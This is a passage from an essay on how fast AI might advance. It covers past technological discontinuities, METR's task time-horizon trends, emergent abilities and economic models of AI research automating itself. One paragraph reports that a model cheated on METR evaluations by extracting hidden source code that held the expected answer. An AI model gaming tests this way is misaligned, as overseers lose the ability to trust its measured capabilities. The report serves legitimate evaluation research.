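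Christiano's usual objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method, or at least a weaker version. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but cites Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as ideas that could have come years earlier. He also argues that a gradual takeoff needs some lasting bottleneck between the first impressive results and superintelligence, and he can't think of one. His failure to think of one is weak evidence, because nobody has built the technology and its bottlenecks may not be obvious yet.

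The new AI might also resemble current systems more than he expects. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges the discoveries behind language models in a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s to step-by-step reasoning in 2024. It argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. The more of these discoveries the new AI builds on, the more of the field's experience will apply to it.

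Byrnes also thought that imitation naturally limited language models to existing human knowledge. Readers objected that reinforcement learning could take the models further, and in mathematics the readers were right. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a simple solution nobody had found. AI has since helped to prove it, which weakens his claim that language models will be mere research tools in the search for a new kind of AI. If AI discovers that new kind itself, the discovery might come sooner than he expected. Byrnes anticipated this possibility and replied that what happens after the discovery would still be the problem.

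### How evidence could tell the views apart

| View | What we should see |
|---|---|
| General intelligence is all or nothing, and AI lacks it | Models fail wherever they need truly new abstractions, until one system succeeds in many unrelated fields at about the same time |
| Generality emerges smoothly | Models handle newer and newer abstractions, with no clear break |
| There is no single capacity | Different skills improve at different times, and very capable systems keep some strange weaknesses |
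| One piece is missing | Adding it makes long projects succeed far more often but barely changes scores on short tasks |
| A brain-like AI will take over | Language models stall before they can run large projects alone, then an obscure method overtakes them with little computing power |

All of these views allow for strange mistakes on easy questions, so such mistakes don't help decide between them. A better test would be to remove a whole field, such as computational complexity theory, from a model's training data and check whether the model reinvents it when given the problems that first inspired it. Another would be to train a model only on what people knew by a certain date and ask it to make later discoveries.

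Ruthenis objects that a model might bridge a gap of a few years by combining known ideas, while few humans could bridge the gap from 1940 to 2020. But researchers could test increasingly capable models on gaps of many lengths. If generality emerges smoothly, the longest gap a model can bridge should grow steadily. If it is all or nothing, progress should stop where recombining known ideas no longer works, then resume abruptly when a model acquires the general method.

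Byrnes's view is the hardest to test in time, because he expects little warning. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (2025) includes a scenario in which language models never become general but still "close the loop" by carrying out the research that improves language models. Rapid gains would then come before general intelligence.

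## Whether measured AI progress has come in jumps

If AI has a threshold like the one some people see in human evolution, it might appear as a jump in measured ability. Christiano doubts that we will see such a jump. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that increases growth and military power almost as much. People will use it, so the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that AI has already transformed. If growth rose from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent, it would pass through 30 percent on the way.

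When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would exist first, but not that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He pointed to the Wright brothers, whose prototypes before the Flyer did not fly at a fifth of its speed. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design and nothing like 10 percent of our effect on the world. Outside obstacles also matter, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if regulators cause most of the delay.

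These cases show that small improvements in a design can have abrupt results, but not how often they do, because Yudkowsky chose them to make the point. A smooth record would not refute him, though, since he expects measures such as world output to look smooth until the end.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) offers a rough base rate for discontinuities, which it defines as advances that take some measure far above its earlier trend. The size of a discontinuity is given in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If an invention takes it to 800 today, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

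A study of 38 trends found that 20 had at least one discontinuity, meaning a sudden gain that would have taken ten years or more at the earlier rate of progress. Many of these trends were so irregular that it was hard to predict their next values. Only ten events clearly produced gains equal to more than a century of earlier progress, and they affected 12 trends. Even this probably overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain one.

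*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. One was the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, apparently built mainly because one famous engineer thought it was a good idea. Others involved thresholds. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were then about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, weight for weight.

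The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was another threshold case. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first one to do it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. This jump in crossing speed didn't require a jump in either the speed or the range of airplanes.

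The survey includes two cases from AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. One is the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other is the accuracy of image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular, won a 2012 competition, though only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

Ten years of progress is a very high threshold for a field that moves this fast. If an ability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A two-year jump would multiply the ability by 64 and still fall below the survey's threshold. The survey is therefore good evidence that enormous jumps are rare, but it has little bearing on smaller jumps that could still matter.

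### The length of task AI can complete

The best-known record of recent progress comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

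METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it is a two-hour task. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

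Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that *b* is about 0.6, so the model should complete about 40 percent of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. An AI with a two-hour horizon can reliably succeed at some two-hour tasks and reliably fail at others. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

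Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for recent models as they stood in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
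| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR originally estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (about 2.9 months) for those released since 2024. METR's tests from November 2026 give a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

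Some of this change comes from the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because its time horizon estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones. Other parts of the method matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

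The scale may also be uneven. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models' horizons rose through this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4's was about 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so progress in those years may look faster than it was.

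But the uneven scale can't explain the later growth, which was all above the easy stretch of the scale. The horizon rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 17 hours with the early Mythos Preview, less than 14 months later, doubling roughly every three months.

Progress on these tasks seems to have sped up, but mostly through a steeper trend rather than a single leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, reviewed a year in which he had thought very fast progress was possible. He says that a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 would have fit that expectation. Progress was instead about 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, even though companies had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

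*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January figures, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

### Models too strong to measure

METR warns that its January task set gives unreliable results above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on five and estimated the times for the rest. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* therefore gives the time horizon of Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours".

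METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, which is well over a year of progress at the recent rate, so a sizable jump could easily go unnoticed in that range.

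A single time horizon can also understate what a model can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR notes that one task set included 19 software projects of more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also built imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

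As the measurements become less reliable, evaluators have to rely more on judgement. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) calls the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". That judgement rests mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. It doesn't show whether the step was larger than expected from the trend.

Progress also looks less impressive on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's ranking of models, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

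### Whether early 2026 was a turning point

Epoch believes that progress on its ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly doubled in speed in early 2024. Progress may have sped up again with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, only two months after Opus 4.6, and restricted to selected organizations because of its hacking ability.

Epoch's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos Preview had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although it was unclear how much better it was in practice at finding them. AI Impacts would not count a seven-month gain as a discontinuity, but Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability dangerous enough to hold the model back.

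The evidence on general ability was less clear. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed it that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He reported that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, but that an outside estimate put it on trend for Epoch's own version. A reader pointed out that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, which the outside estimate had converted to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. The model may therefore have been a jump for Anthropic but not for the field, especially since Anthropic had previously been behind on Epoch's index.

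Todd considered four explanations for the apparent jump:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up.
- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep repeating.
- AI was learning general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that would carry over from tasks of several weeks to tasks of several months.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

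He found the first two most plausible. The reader who had pointed out the shared data doubted the third, because a junior programmer who can handle a project of several weeks can't necessarily run one that lasts years.

Todd suggested watching whether METR would find an 80 percent horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview. METR estimated 3.1 hours for an early version, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7. The 3.1-hour estimate is 2.7 times the figure for Opus 4.6, which is about six months of progress at METR's usual rate. Only two months separated the models, so the early version was about four months ahead of trend on this measure. Its 50 percent horizon was 1.45 times that of Opus 4.6, almost exactly what the trend predicts for two months. Both estimates are very uncertain.

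Revenue was also hard to interpret. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, total growth would have sped up even if each company had kept growing at the same rate.

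By November there was stronger evidence of an acceleration, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. The twofold estimate comes from Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the estimate is right, it means that the trend steepened again, not that one model leapt ahead.

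### Scores that leap from near zero

Scores on some individual tests have changed much more sharply. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

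Scores from only the beginning and end of an eight-month period can't show whether this apparent jump was sudden or gradual. The 30-point difference between the two setups also shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model. And a score near zero doesn't indicate whether a model is close to succeeding.

Researchers had already argued about similar leaps in older language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, models below a certain size got almost no multi-digit arithmetic problems right, but above that size accuracy rose quickly.

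Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model has an equal and independent chance of getting each digit right. If only a perfect answer counts, the score appears to jump even when accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect ten-digit answer |
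|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the sudden leap in scores became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

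This explains many leaps in scores, but a leap can still matter in practice. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain the leaps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

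Some jumps may be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave smaller models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller scale. In the best cases, they could predict a jump in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

### What a smooth trend leaves open

METR's measurements make it unlikely that any public model up to early 2026 was several years ahead of its predecessors at software tasks. They can't rule out jumps of a few months, because the estimates are too uncertain and leading models are released too far apart.

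Scores can also rise smoothly while what AI can achieve jumps, because AI capability has no natural scale. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where the first successes could transform the world but later improvements in the success rate would matter far less. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a small improvement in ability can have very large consequences.

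Sometimes a smooth trend even makes a jump predictable. A ballistic missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, and in the 1950s that was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in transatlantic crossing speeds. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than airplanes could have forecast the jump. To make a similar forecast for AI, we would need to know which ability has to reach what level, and we can't learn that from METR's trend.

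The trend does give a rough idea of how much warning weaker versions might provide. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. At the rate METR first measured, the same growth would take more than three years. Christiano is probably right that slightly worse systems will come first, but they could transform the world before much better ones arrive only if companies adopted them within months and regulators allowed it.

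## When AI research by AI becomes self-sustaining

People have done most of the work behind recent AI progress, with growing help from AI. If AI systems take over the research, every improvement will also strengthen the workforce that looks for the next one. But each discovery also leaves fewer easy ones to make. Whether an intelligence explosion follows, as I. J. Good was certain it would, depends on which effect is stronger.

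### The growth equation

Economists describe these two effects with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version for AI, *A* is software efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power, *A* has doubled. Its proportional growth rate is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*<sup>*a*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*b*</sup>

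Here *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If *a* is 0.5, they make it only 41 percent faster, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for results. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once *A* has doubled.

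Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When *A* doubles, those computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* doubles too. With *R* proportional to *A*, the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*<sup>*a*−*b*</sup>

Doubling *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>*a*</sup> because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2<sup>*b*</sup> because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates only if the ratio *a*/*b* exceeds 1. Researchers call this ratio the returns to research, *r*, and it plays the same role as *k* in the nuclear pile.

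If *a* − *b* is 0.2 and the first doubling takes four months, each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 months, 3.5 months, 3.0 months and so on, which add up to 4 / (1 − 2<sup>−0.2</sup>), or about 31 months. At that point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. If *a* − *b* is −0.2 instead, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last.

| | *a* − *b* = 0.2 | *a* − *b* = 0 | *a* − *b* = −0.2 |
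|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 5th doubling | 2.3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10th doubling | 5 weeks | 4 months | 14 months |
| 20th doubling | 9 days | 4 months | 4.6 years |
| All 20 (a millionfold gain) | 29 months | 6.7 years | 34 years |

No real process could follow the first column to the end. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware has a maximum speed. As AI approaches physical limits, *r* must drop below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Long procedures could slow the loop much earlier. By the tenth doubling in the example, efficiency doubles every five weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers might get around this by repeatedly improving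 a model they have already trained, but it is unclear how much they can improve it that way.

Even if the loop slows down later, it could start with a burst of progress, because automation would enlarge the research workforce all at once. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about half a million to do research that would take a person a day. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, it could give one company the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now.

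Suppose this made progress ten times faster at first, and *a* − *b* were −0.2. The first doubling of efficiency would take 12 days instead of four months. Progress would then slow, returning to its old pace after about two years, when efficiency had risen 100,000-fold. At the old pace, that rise would have taken five and a half years. So gains can be rapid even if *r* doesn't exceed 1, though *r* must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

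*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of self-amplification at a stability boundary rather than at general intelligence or any other particular level of intelligence. An AI as able as von Neumann could leave *r* at 0.8, in which case self-improvement would eventually fizzle, to use Yudkowsky's term.

### What past research says about the ratio

Estimating *r* is easier than estimating *a* and *b* separately. If effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, the two effects must have balanced, so *a* times the growth of effort equals *b* times the growth of efficiency. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort then gives *r*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1.

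Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reached higher figures in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research, with 90 percent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes a loop that slows down.

Across the three subfields, *a* averages 1.40 and *b* averages 1.01. Chan and colleagues put these values into the growth equation and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months AI progresses ten times as fast as today.

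The 17-month estimate depends on a surprisingly high value of *a*, 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Two other recent models of AI research assume that *a* can't exceed 1. If both exponents were half as large, their ratio *r*, which determines whether progress accelerates, would be the same. But the difference between them, which determines how quickly it accelerates, would be halved, so it would take about 32 months to reach the tenfold speed.

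Much of the work on how large a software explosion might be comes from Forethought, a research nonprofit, where Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set one off. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then simulated its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relying mainly on trends in how efficiently AI achieves a given level of performance. They let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, the initial speed-up from automation range from 2 to 32 times, and the remaining room for improvement range from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They estimated about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time.

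The room for improvement is the most speculative of the three inputs. Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could exceed that of the human brain and had others review the answers. In an online discussion of the paper, he accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range used in the simulations, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the returns to efficiency research, 1.07.

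| Source | Estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 across three subfields |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (middle of range) | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | none given |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All the central estimates are at or above 1, but the ranges extend well below it. Their agreement doesn't add much confidence, because the estimates draw on overlapping research and could share the same errors.

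Estimates of *r* may be too high because computing power grew enormously during the years they cover, and some advances in software need large amounts of it. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. On fixed hardware, researchers might therefore find fewer useful improvements than the estimates imply. Other errors could make *r* look too low. Most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better tool use. They also count a more capable researcher as several ordinary ones, though no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a genius.

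Even the count of researchers is approximate, because Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing in each field, which leaves out people in neighboring fields whose work contributed. Existing estimates also measure the cost of training a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running one.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI research takes computing power both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. If more labor can't substitute for computing power, a vast AI workforce will spend most of its time waiting for experiments, and the supply of computing power will cap research effort.

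*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how effort grows as a project adds researchers but no computing power, assuming the two inputs start equally important.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
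| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labor can only double research effort. Whenever σ is below 1, *R* eventually stops rising with *A*, and the loop can accelerate only if *b* is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative *b* fairly implausible, because a fixed group of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

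One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power can replace labor, comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as we would expect if it can easily replace labor. The estimate is 2.58, high enough for a software explosion to be possible.

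Their second version counts experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This version estimates σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

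Both estimates rest on the same 27 annual observations. Adding the size of training runs should not have changed the result if the first version were correct, which favors the second. But the first relies on somewhat better data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs, or nine times as much for research as for training, although the definitions may differ. A wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but the second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed over the years.

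Ho and Whitfill also regard experiments as a possible bottleneck, and they argue that researchers should run new experiments to inform the debate. A company could give research teams random amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

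Whether AI research by AI becomes self-sustaining depends heavily on how well small experiments predict what will work in the largest models. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same computers can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A one-time gain like this raises the limit that computing power places on research but doesn't remove it. The limit would keep rising if AI kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but small tests may reveal little about ideas that work only at large scale.

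Training could be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they exceed what the available training computers can exploit. AI researchers could then invent methods that would be useless until someone built more computers. Past data can't rule this out, because computing power was growing throughout.

### Before AI can do all the research

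Most of these calculations begin when AI has fully automated AI research. Until then, the tasks that only people can do may limit overall progress. Tadepalli adds these tasks to the model and objects to treating researchers as interchangeable. Treating them this way would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

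In Tadepalli's model, AI can improve by using less computing power on the tasks it has already mastered or by mastering a larger share of the tasks. Neither alone is enough to make AI research self-sustaining. If AI only becomes more efficient, the project eventually has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If it only masters more tasks, the project spreads the same computers across more work without adding any AI researchers.

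The tasks that still require humans limit how much AI can increase research output, but this limit rises steeply as AI learns to do more of the tasks. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how well one research task can replace another, unlimited AI labor would multiply research output by at most six if AI could do half the tasks. The limit is about 370 at 90 percent of tasks and more than 100,000 at 99 percent. Progress can therefore accelerate even if AI never learns to do every task, provided the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

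Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of times that people need for different tasks to estimate how fast it is shrinking. The estimated returns to research are 3.45 for ability, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, which occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations.

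The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and existing sources differ on that rate by a factor of ten. When the simulations are ranked by this rate, none in the slowest fifth leads to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. If computing power is a serious bottleneck, the 49 percent figure is too high.

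Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research by AI is already self-sustaining. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research (*r*), the amount by which better AI increases research effort, and the amount by which greater efficiency improves AI. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. If *r* is 1 and past data on how computing power raises the index still apply, the process sustains itself when each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

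Cunningham and colleagues compare this with experience using the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity quadrupled between the two models, as Anthropic staff reported in a survey, each point raised it by about 9 percent. Cunningham's team thinks the reported gain is very likely too high, so the loop was probably still well below the threshold on average. But each point seems to raise productivity more than it used to.

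The threshold is as uncertain as the comparison. In one cited estimate, efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so the loop would already sustain itself at 9 percent. But research inputs have probably grown faster than that lately, which would raise the threshold again.

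Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose a training method has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's computing needs by a factor of a thousand would only about double overall efficiency, because the other part would still need as much as before. Some improvements also have an obvious limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" in areas that suit AI, which may end when the neglected parts become the bottleneck.

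They also think progress is more likely to accelerate at first in narrow abilities than in broad ones. AI could rapidly get better at optimizing algorithms, and at other tasks whose answers are easy to check, while improving slowly at messier work. Rapid gains would then come without general intelligence, unless the narrow system discovered a learning method that helped with everything else.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

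The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, combines several of these ideas in a more detailed model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The group takes some of the inputs from data but describes the rest as "intuitive guesses".

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend to the task length such an AI would need to handle. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and labor, and for AI's own contribution to research. It can also make the trend steeper over time, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

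In the second stage, AI develops research taste, or good judgement about research. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all of the project's research and has taste as good as the best human researcher's. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when it masters coding, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up the work.

The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. In the model, an AI is superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, it leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the typical professional. In some simulations, AI reaches that level within months. In others, the acceleration dies out, and AI becomes superintelligent only after people supply more computing power.

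Taste matters most in the third stage because an AI that chooses better experiments learns more from the same computers. Faster coding helps less because the AI soon runs out of computers on which to test its code. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even with no further gains in coding or computing power. The group calls this a "taste-only singularity". Its condition is another form of the requirement that *a* exceed *b*, with the quality of experiments replacing the number of researchers.

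This is a plausible answer to the computing bottleneck, but it relies on research taste, which is very hard to measure. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose settings that produce a taste-only singularity in 38 percent of simulations. Many of the other simulations still reach superintelligence fairly quickly. The median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence under Lifland's settings is five years.

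Lifland's own forecast in December 2025 was somewhat faster than the model's.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the chances mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He also expected projects with abundant AI labor to move toward research that needs fewer large experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, trusted the model less for predicting the speed of takeoff than for predicting dates.

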